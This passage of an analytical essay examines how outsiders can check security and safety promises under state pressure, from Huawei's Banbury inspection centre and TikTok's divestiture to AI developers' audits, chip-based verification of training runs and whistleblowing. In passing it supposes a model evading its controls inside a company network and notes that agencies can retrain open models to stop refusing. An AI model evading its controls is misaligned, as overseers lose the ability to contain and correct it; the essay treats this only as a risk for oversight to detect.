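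Inspectors with enough access can examine the current version of a product fairly well, but they can vouch for an update only if they check it too. A company's ability to refuse its government depends on law and politics in its home country, and inspectors can learn very little about that from the company's code.

### The evaluation centre in Banbury

In November 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. The centre's staff looked for weaknesses in equipment Huawei sold to British telecoms operators. Huawei owned the centre, agreed its annual budget and, according to the telecoms blogger Priezkalns, paid to set it up.

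An inspector that belongs to the company it inspects sounds worthless, so the government added protections, which the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes:

- The centre's staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. GCHQ led the appointment of senior managers.
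- From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired it. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, but GCHQ had the final say in any disagreement.
- The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year, at the government's expense, whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. For 2018 they found one minor fault, which was that Huawei sometimes delivered equipment and code late.

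The centre had access to Huawei's source code. In 2018 its staff evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators. The oversight board published its full analysis, with no confidential annex, and every member agreed to it, including those from Huawei. The report found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, so the company evidently didn't control what the inspectors wrote.

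### Matching the code to the equipment

Network equipment runs binaries, which are files of machine instructions that other software produces from source code. Huawei's developers in China built the binaries that British operators installed, while the inspectors in Banbury read the source code. Unless the inspectors could show that this code had produced those binaries, they might be studying harmless code while the network ran something different.

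The natural check is to rebuild the product from its source code and compare the result with the binary from China. The two can differ, but the inspectors must be able to explain any differences. The inspectors couldn't do this for Huawei's products on a useful scale. Some of Huawei's tools could produce different results from the same code, its build computers contained leftovers from earlier work, and the inspectors couldn't easily recreate many of its build set-ups. By 2018 they had a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it didn't fit the rest of the network.

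The inspectors couldn't be sure that the code they examined was the code British networks were running. The oversight board blamed Huawei's disorderly way of building software and didn't allege any attempt to hide something. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded that Huawei had supplied eight matching product builds during 2020, ten years after the centre opened. Huawei also committed to providing matching code for all network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The inspectors would have had to repeat the comparison after each update, because a match for one version doesn't carry over to the next.

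### Engineering quality and state interference

From 2018 the board gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. In 2019 it reported no material progress. Inspectors were still finding basic mistakes such as default passwords, and some serious flaws had remained from one version to the next. Huawei had announced it would spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board called this no more than an initial budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

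Huawei later got better at fixing vulnerabilities, and in 2020 it fixed every one that the centre reported, but the board still found no overall improvement in the quality of its software. The board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, which shows how much the inspections still depended on Huawei's cooperation.

The NCSC did not believe that the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. That cleared Huawei of a serious suspicion, but it gave British operators limited reassurance, because hackers can exploit an accidental defect as easily as a deliberate one.

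### Why Britain excluded Huawei

In January 2020 Britain still planned to keep Huawei in a smaller role. The NCSC (2020) advised operators to keep "high risk vendors" out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and to limit them to 35% of the rest of their new 5G and full-fibre networks. It classed Huawei as one partly because of its poor engineering, and partly because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 could be used to order the company to harm Britain, a risk that better engineering would not have removed.

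On May 15 the US government tightened its sanctions on Huawei, cutting it off from chips designed or made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or build them with new and untested tools. It thought gaining confidence in the results would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. The sanctions also appeared to stop Huawei from sending designs and binaries to the centre in Banbury, because the centre belonged to a sanctioned company.

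In July the government announced that operators must not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year, as the MP Gillian Keegan explains on her website. They would have to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*. In November Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company so that its work could continue.

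American sanctions had changed the products the inspectors would have to examine and had nearly stopped them from examining anything. The inspectors had found no Chinese plot between January and July. Washington had long pressed Britain to exclude Huawei, so ministers may have welcomed a technical reason to do it. But the NCSC's reasoning is persuasive, because the inspectors had struggled for years with products they knew and would have had to start again with new ones.

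### TikTok's plan for American data

ByteDance negotiated with US officials throughout 2021 and 2022 over a plan known as Project Texas. A separate American subsidiary would look after US users' protected data, which TikTok would store with the American company Oracle. Independent directors acceptable to the US government would oversee the subsidiary. Oracle would review TikTok's source code, finishing its initial review within 180 days. The government could temporarily shut the app down if TikTok ran unreviewed code or broke the rules on protected data. TikTok carried out parts of the plan without waiting for an agreement, and said in 2024 that it had spent more than $2 billion doing so.

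Aaronson, Edgar and Klein (2024), in *Brief of National Security Professors Aaronson, Edgar, and Klein as Amicus Curiae*, argued that the plan offered "unprecedented safeguards". Officials agreed that it would help, but rejected it as insufficient. The D.C. Circuit (2024) set out their objections:

- ByteDance would still write the app's code, including the recommendation engine that chooses which videos people see.
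- Some data about American users could still go to ByteDance.
- Oracle might not be able to review the code adequately. Even if it verified every line, China could exert influence through commercial features that a code review would miss.
- The government could use the shutdown power only after certain breaches, and not whenever its intelligence agencies saw a danger.
- The subsidiary's staff would not resist Chinese demands passed on through ByteDance.

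The plan would still have required officials to trust ByteDance, and they had reasons not to. These came from insiders and journalists, not from Oracle's reviews. Former employees had disclosed that TikTok staff shared American users' data on internal systems that ByteDance employees in China could open, and Forbes had reported that ByteDance employees misused such data even after the new subsidiary existed.

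The Huawei case supports the officials' doubts about code review. Vetted specialists in Banbury needed years to match a few builds, and TikTok's developers would presumably have changed their app far more often. But the government never let the full plan run, so nobody knows how well Oracle would have done. The court deferred to the government's national security judgment.

### The Supreme Court and the sale

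In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance gave up control of the American business. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, decided on January 17, 2025. The justices relied on the government's interest in keeping the data of 170 million American users from China. They didn't decide whether the fear of Chinese propaganda would have been enough by itself, and they did not consider the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, noted that TikTok's software might be too large and complex for anyone to detect illegal transfers of data.

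President Trump repeatedly postponed the TikTok ban while his administration negotiated a sale, which closed on January 22, 2026. According to TechInformed, Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX would each own 15% of the new joint venture. ByteDance would keep 19.9%, and affiliates of its existing investors would hold 30.1%. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reported that the venture was worth about $14 billion and that TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on its seven-member board.

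The settlement leaves much of the inspection problem unsolved. The joint venture licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American users' data, which the company says will keep outsiders from manipulating what people see. Retraining changes what the algorithm has learned but doesn't necessarily remove anything from the code ByteDance wrote.

The 2024 law also requires a sale to rule out "any cooperation" with ByteDance on operating the algorithm. Trump deemed the proposed framework sufficient in an executive order, and the law leaves that decision to the president. A licence for a single copy might meet the requirement, but regular updates from ByteDance would look very much like the cooperation Congress prohibited. Public accounts of the deal don't show which kind of licence it includes.

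Oracle now audits whether the joint venture follows its security terms. Oracle would already have had a conflict of interest under the earlier plan, because it would have been auditing a customer. The conflict is greater now because Oracle has an executive on the venture's board and owns part of the business, so a damaging audit would reduce the value of its stake.

### The reply that nobody has shown state direction

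Both companies said their critics had suspicions but no proof. Huawei (2019) claimed that the board's report confirmed its equipment had "no backdoors". TikTok and ByteDance called the American concerns "speculative", according to CBS News.

Huawei overstated what the inspectors had found. The inspectors had not attributed the known defects to the Chinese state, but they also couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code in use. A deliberate flaw could easily have passed for a mistake among several hundred accidental ones. Still, over eight years, vetted specialists with access to the source code had made no public finding of Chinese interference. That is fairly good evidence about the products they examined, and much better than a company's own denial.

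TikTok had a stronger reply on one point, because the US government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. But the government also said that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands. The D.C. Circuit found it "striking" that TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction, and added that the lack of evidence of manipulation in the United States might only reflect how little officials could see.

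A clean record also doesn't show what a company would do if its government gave it an order. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that officials could act on a reasonable prediction even if China had never used TikTok to get Americans' data. China had vowed to block any sale of the algorithm, so ByteDance could not fully comply with the American law unless Beijing agreed, which is some evidence of Beijing's power over the company.

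The companies are right, though, that a test based on what a government *could* order is almost impossible for them to pass. Good behaviour and inspections would not change the Chinese law that worried the NCSC. If that law is decisive, officials should say so at the start instead of spending years negotiating over code reviews. They should also expect other countries to apply the same test to American companies.

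### Foreign users of American AI services

The NCSC's criteria for a high-risk vendor would support such a test. They include the "formal and informal" influence of the vendor's home state, its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and laws that let the state direct the vendor in ways that conflict with British law. The agency warned operators not to assume that every high-risk vendor is Chinese. It wrote the criteria for telecoms networks, but a British hospital or bank could reasonably apply them to the makers of Claude or ChatGPT.

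Such a customer can learn something about what the model does today by testing it, and Britain's AI Security Institute can test more deeply when a developer agrees. Neither has the kind of access that the Banbury centre had. Reading a model's weights wouldn't help as much as reading source code, because nobody can yet interpret billions of numbers line by line. Huawei's British customers at least had the binary, but a closed model runs on servers that the developer controls, so its customers can't confirm that the version answering them is the one the institute tested.

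Updates are an even bigger gap in inspection. A telecoms operator can delay installing new software, but an AI company can change its model or filters overnight without its customers doing anything. A large customer could ask for the arrangement the Pentagon has with Anthropic, in which the model stays fixed until the customer has tested and approved a new version. That customer would wait longer for safety fixes, and most customers are too small to get such terms.

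Foreigners have unusually direct evidence about whether Anthropic could refuse its government, and it is mixed. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and won a court ruling against most of the government's punishment. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same in a similar dispute with Beijing. But in June 2026 Anthropic cut off its foreign users within hours of a US government order. The limits it was willing to fight for, on surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons, also don't give foreign customers much protection.

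No public evidence shows that the US government has made an AI company secretly alter a model to harm foreign users. An American company could fairly call the fear of such sabotage speculative, as TikTok did with fears about China, though the reported payment to RSA Security makes the fear harder to dismiss. Britain also has less reason to fear sabotage by the US, its ally, than by China.

Losing the service is the better-documented danger. In 2020 Britain's NCSC told operators that relied on Huawei to help run their networks to be ready to replace it at short notice, because a new American sanction might suddenly stop Huawei's work. A hospital or bank that depends on an American model could prepare similarly, by keeping a second supplier or an open-weight model that it can run itself, without first settling whether the developer would defy the US government.

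## Which safety promises outsiders can check in each political system

A backup supplier protects a hospital from losing its AI model, but doesn't help it check whether the developer kept its safety promises. The hospital needs evidence from inside the company to do that, and governments have affected the release of such evidence very differently from case to case.

| Case | Channel | Secrecy | Effect on disclosure | Effect on staff dissent | Effect on compliance | How the facts emerged |
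|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Seoul pledges | Public request | Open | More published frameworks | Little | Partial; some promises later weakened | Company websites, watchdogs |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Contract talks, then blacklisting | Private, then open | More, through the courts | Rivals' staff backed Anthropic | Kept its two limits on use | Lawsuits |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon | Contract | Mostly secret | Extracts only | Open protest, a senior resignation | Unknown | Company posts, staff, a records lawsuit |
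| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | Export order; private request | Standards unpublished | Delays became harder to interpret | None reported | No known breach | Company statements, leaked letters |
| RSA Security | Reported payment | About nine years | Contract never confirmed | Unknown | Suspect generator stayed the default | Leaked documents, unnamed sources |
| Apple in Britain | Legal order with a gag | About a month | Apple couldn't confirm the order | None reported | Withdrew the feature openly | Press leak, tribunal |
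| AI cryptography research | Private request | About two months | Methods and dates withheld | Private frustration | Some safety tests may have stopped | Press, then a joint statement |
| Alibaba and Log4j | Reporting rule, then suspension | Ministry published no penalty | More reason to tell the state first | Unknown | Late report to the ministry | Chinese newspaper, American review board |
| DeepSeek and its rivals | Travel limits, chip guidance | Unpublished | Effect unknown | None public on severe risks | Release policy too new to judge | Unnamed sources, tests of open models |
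| EU, British and Californian oversight | Published law; testing by agreement | Rules open, most reports confidential | More, mainly to officials | Some legal protection | Largely untested | Companies, Britain's testers, the Commission |
| Huawei and TikTok | Inspection, then exclusion or sale | Huawei reports open, TikTok talks private | Detailed on Huawei's defects | Former TikTok staff spoke out | Neither could rule out orders from Beijing | Inspectors, insiders, courts |

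Companies mostly announced the pressure themselves when it stopped something customers were using or waiting for. Anthropic had to explain why Fable had disappeared, and OpenAI why only about 20 companies could use GPT-5.6. When customers couldn't see any effect, as with RSA's generator or the pause in cryptography research, they learned about the pressure from leaks and reporters.

### Courts, press, elections and secrecy

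The biggest difference between the political systems is what outsiders can learn through the courts. The Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic became public because Anthropic sued, and The Intercept also obtained the contract pages by suing. EU companies can challenge the Commission in court. Chinese courts have produced no comparable disclosures about AI companies, and the fullest account of Alibaba's dealings with its ministry came from an American board.

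Reporters with unnamed sources have exposed private pressure in all three systems, and a Chinese newspaper was first to report Alibaba's suspension. But foreign outlets did most of the reporting on travel limits and chip guidance in China, where domestic editors also depend on officials.

Elections give American and European legislators a reason to question the executive, but they can also remove a promise's official backing, as the change of US president did in 2025. Congress has considered firmer rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure. Federal rules could be stronger than California's,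 but replacing California's would leave companies answerable only to the government that also pressures them informally.

National-security secrecy varies much less between political systems. American officials can classify test results, British officials can forbid a company to mention an order, and Chinese officials can publish nothing. The EU's rules also make exceptions for national security.

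Secret federal contracts can override even California's published law. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body. Suppose a Pentagon contract forbids a developer from disclosing any failure on a classified network, and a failure there meets California's definition of a critical safety incident. The developer would normally have to tell the state within 15 days, but the contract might remove that duty, and the public couldn't read the contract to check. A court might read "strictly" narrowly, which would let fewer contracts override the law.

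The same law handles redactions better, because outsiders can at least see that something is missing. A developer may remove material from its published documents to protect national security, but it must say what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years.

### What an outsider could find out about seven promises

Outsiders can most easily check a promise when breaking it would show up in a product they can use or would harm someone outside the company. Most of the evidence in this table therefore concerns released models.

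| Promise | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on customers' use | Tests of public models; court records | Tests of public models | Tests of public models |
| Pausing | Company statements | Weights, once published | Company statements |
| Testing before release | Summaries required by California | Model cards, some outside reports | Public summaries in some cases |
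| Reporting incidents | Anonymised Californian totals from 2027; lawsuits | Occasional penalties and leaks | News of formal inquiries |
| Publishing findings | Papers that appear | Papers that appear | Papers that appear |
| Securing models | Certificates; thefts that surface | Very little on unreleased models | Certificates; thefts that surface |
| Protecting staff | Policies, lawsuits, open letters | Almost nothing | Policies, lawsuits, open letters |

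A government can make a company drop a limit on how customers use its model by refusing to buy until it does. If an ordinary customer broke the limit, the company would probably notice, because it can monitor requests on its own servers. On a classified network, only the military and perhaps a few cleared engineers could notice. An outsider can check whether the public model refuses a forbidden request, but a government may have a version that complies. Any agency that downloads a Chinese open model can retrain it to stop refusing.

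A promise to pause is much harder to check, because outsiders can see that a company has stopped releasing models but not that it has stopped training them. The company's board can withdraw the promise, as Anthropic's did, and officials worried about a foreign rival could press the company to carry on. Staff and data-centre operators would know if training continued. Large developers must normally send California's emergency services office a summary every three months of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but those summaries are confidential. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model on the market, though the AI Act's research exemption may cover a model still in training. In China, outsiders can tell from published weights that a company trained a model, but only after the training is done.

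Officials have little reason to forbid testing before release, but they can classify the results or put a subject such as code-breaking off limits. Staff and outside testers would notice if a company skipped its tests. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement with each new model. The law bans false statements, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The EU's AI Office gets fuller reports than the public does. Outsiders can test a Chinese open model themselves to learn how dangerous it is, but they can't learn from those tests whether the developer knew of the danger before releasing it.

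Outsiders would notice an unreported incident mainly if it harmed one of them. Hugging Face could have announced the July break-in even if OpenAI had stayed silent. If a model evades its controls inside the company's network, only staff are likely to know. A state can use classification, a gag order or, under California's exception, a contract to stop the company from reporting an incident.

Outsiders can rarely tell when a company has broken a promise to publish its findings, because they can't see what it has left unpublished. Officials can ask for silence privately, as the NSA did over cryptography, or require it by a published rule, as China does for unpatched software flaws. When a developer writes up a sensitive finding, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the text, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal what the text says. Once the developer released the finding, anyone could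 confirm that it matched the hash and work out how long the developer had held it back. Until then, outsiders could count the hashes that had no matching paper, unless officials banned the hashes too.

Governments are most likely to support the promise to secure models, at least against foreign thieves, though they could secretly demand a copy of the weights. The company may never notice a careful theft, and an intelligence agency might detect it first. Certificates give outsiders a little evidence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Anthropic has a certificate under ISO 27001, an information security standard, and that OpenAI has promised outside audits of its security. A certificate shows that a company manages security systematically, but not that it could keep out a determined intelligence service.

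The employee is usually the first to notice when a company breaks a promise to protect staff, but may be bound to silence or unable to prove it. The clearest example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) is Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who risked nearly $2 million in 2024 by refusing to sign the company's old exit agreement. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which the executive denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

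California law makes such cases easier to win for the people it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished the employee anyway. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Coons proposed adding federal protection to the annual defence bill, and their version would also cover contractors.

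European law already protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, as Koivula and Koch explain. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a developer report breaches and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Officials should normally report back within three months on what they have done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An engineer in San Francisco could perhaps use the tool, but European law would do little to protect the engineer's job. In all three systems, the state can also punish staff through powers that a company doesn't control, such as security clearances in the United States or travel permission in China.

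### Third-party audits

Auditors could check most of these promises, since they would see what the public can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for such audits. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and covers the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so even a good audit can't currently rule out that a company is lying on government orders.

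Homewood and colleagues study a narrower exercise, a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework but not whether the framework is good enough. A company could therefore pass by weakening the framework first. In the paper's minimal version, an accounting firm reads material such as policies and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the fullest version, accountants and technical experts also examine the company's systems, and the public gets a summary. Only the fullest version would give outsiders much evidence about state pressure, because under the minimal version a company could truthfully announce a review that had found a serious breach.

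Staff may censor themselves in front of reviewers, although Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. Reviewers also create a security risk. One study found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. This risk would give officials a respectable reason to restrict an audit, even if they also wanted to hide its results.

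Auditors need the host government to let them see sensitive material and publish their conclusions. If the US government treated a model as controlled technology, a foreign auditor might need an export licence. In China, the 2021 rules on software flaws would stop a company from telling a foreign auditor about an unpublished flaw. In the EU, developers still decide how much of an independent evaluator's findings to publish.

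Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be "free from commercial or political influence", but the safeguards in their summary mostly address commercial influence. They include disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and waiting periods before auditors take industry jobs. The paper also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. This body would help to exclude incompetent auditors and those too close to the companies. But officials who didn't want an audit to draw attention to problems might pressure the body, because it controls auditors' livelihoods. Another proposal, to require audits in government contracts, would give the Pentagon a say in the audits of its own suppliers.

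Making audits compulsory wouldn't remove this problem. In a letter to the Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others asked for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently" (ARI, 2026). They are right that a company can cancel a voluntary audit that becomes embarrassing. The duty that California's legislators dropped would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly. But a legal duty mainly protects the auditor from the company. To protect the auditor from officials too, the law would need to guarantee that audits are published and limit the government's power to choose or dismiss auditors.

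### Evidence from chips and data centres

Computers could provide some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how one country could check that another's rules for projects using thousands of AI chips for several months are being followed. An inspector would have to confirm that the declared work was what the developer claimed, and that no large undeclared project was running.

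To check a declared training run, the inspector could ask for copies of the model saved at regular intervals, choose two consecutive copies at random, and repeat the training between them. If the result didn't roughly match the later copy, the declaration would be suspect. The inspector could then use power meters and other sensors to check whether the declared work accounted for all the computing. That check is difficult because a chip may use anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the task. The inspector could also tap the connections between chips, or use security features inside the chips to record their work.

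These methods are well suited to checking a promise to pause, since a company can't train a leading model without a lot of computing power. They could also help confirm that a company tested the model it released. They would reveal much less about a suppressed incident report or a threatened employee.

The host government would have to let inspectors put equipment in its data centres and track where chips go. It would reasonably worry that the equipment could be used for spying or sabotage, so both sides would need to examine it. China, which has questioned Nvidia about possible tracking functions, would presumably be suspicious of chips that report on their own work. Baker and colleagues think a cheater could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost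 $120 billion.

### Insiders as inspectors

People can report violations that sensors miss. In *Societal Verification* (1993), the physicist Rotblat proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should make it every citizen's legal right and duty to report violations to an international authority. A secret weapons programme needs many specialists, and one of them might talk. In a 1958 poll in six democracies, at least half of respondents in each country said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Among scientists and engineers, 84% said they would, compared with 69% of others, though scientists and engineers were only about 1.5% of the sample. It is also much easier to tell a pollster this than to report one's own government.

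Large AI projects also involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a state could confine a violation to a small, loyal group, and automation could reduce the number of people who need to know. A safety promise is less clear-cut than a ban on nuclear weapons, so an employee who sees a test cancelled may not know whether the cancellation broke a promise.

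Rotblat accepted the general view that citizen reporting would probably not work well in undemocratic countries, but thought the question deserved another look. He argued that a dictatorship that joined the treaty would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. Other countries would treat a refusal to join as a warning. His argument depends on the treaty, and no comparable AI agreement obliges China or the United States to host such an office, so for now an employee who contacts a foreign authority relies on domestic law for protection.

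Baker and colleagues suggest a way around surveillance. The host government would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control, and every visit would last the same time so that nobody could identify an informant by the length of the visit. A state that wanted to hide something would be reluctant to agree. Foreign intelligence is the only one of the paper's six methods that might work without the host's cooperation, but a spy agency usually can't show the public how it knows something.

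### Inspection between rival states

Governments have faced a similar problem with weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting country a dangerous military advantage, and that often no arrangement does both.

In their model, a state that secretly tries to arm succeeds in a given period with probability *λ*, and its rival then finds out. If the attempt fails, the rival still detects it with probability *τ*, so the overall chance of discovery is *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *λ* is 10%. If the rival relies on spying that detects 5% of failed attempts, the chance of discovery is 14.5%. With inspectors who detect 80%, it is 82%. A deal can last only if the cheater expects to lose more by getting caught than it gains by arming. Inspectors make that more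 likely, but they may also learn where to strike, which gives the inspected state a reason to keep them out.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the obstruction made it look guilty. Between the world wars, countries were more successful at limiting large warships, which they could count through espionage without inspecting one another's bases. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons each side could monitor by itself.

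For AI, the trade-off depends on what inspectors need to know. A power meter reveals fairly little about a model, but an inspector checking for dangerous hacking abilities might learn about software flaws that the host's spies still use, or find out how to steal the weights. The host government would have to accept that risk, which is much smaller for an open-weight model because rivals can already download it. But the developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public, so inspecting it then can prevent less harm.

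### When the state can silence both checkers

An auditor makes a company's silence more reassuring only if the auditor would report incidents when the company can't. Suppose again that any quarter has a 20% chance of a serious incident. State pressure silences the company in two-thirds of incidents, and the company misses 10% of the rest, so it reports 30% overall. An auditor misses 20% of incidents, independently of the company's mistakes. Of 3,000 quarters, 600 contain an incident, and officials silence the company in about 400 of those.

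| | Auditor beyond the state's reach | Same pressure silences the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents the company doesn't report | 400 + 10% of 200 = 420 | 400 + 10% of 200 = 420 |
| Incidents neither reports | 20% of 420 = 84 | 400 + 20% of 20 = 404 |
| Quarters in which both are silent | 2,400 + 84 = 2,484 | 2,400 + 404 = 2,804 |
| Chance that joint silence hides an incident | 84 ÷ 2,484 = 3.4% | 404 ÷ 2,804 = 14.4% |

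Without an auditor, the chance would be 14.9%, so an auditor whom the same officials can silence barely lowers it. Even if that auditor never missed an incident, the chance would fall only to 14.3%. An auditor whom officials couldn't silence would lower it as much by catching just one incident in 20.

An auditor who repeated whatever the company said would also add nothing, which is why proposals for audits concentrate on fees and conflicts of interest. The calculation shows that independence from the state matters too. Two auditors in the same country may be no better than one if the same ministry can pressure both. An auditor abroad is harder to silence, but it needs the company's cooperation to examine a closed model, and the company's government may forbid the company to cooperate. If the developer had already publicly promised the audit and a date for its results, outsiders would at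 least notice if the results didn't appear.
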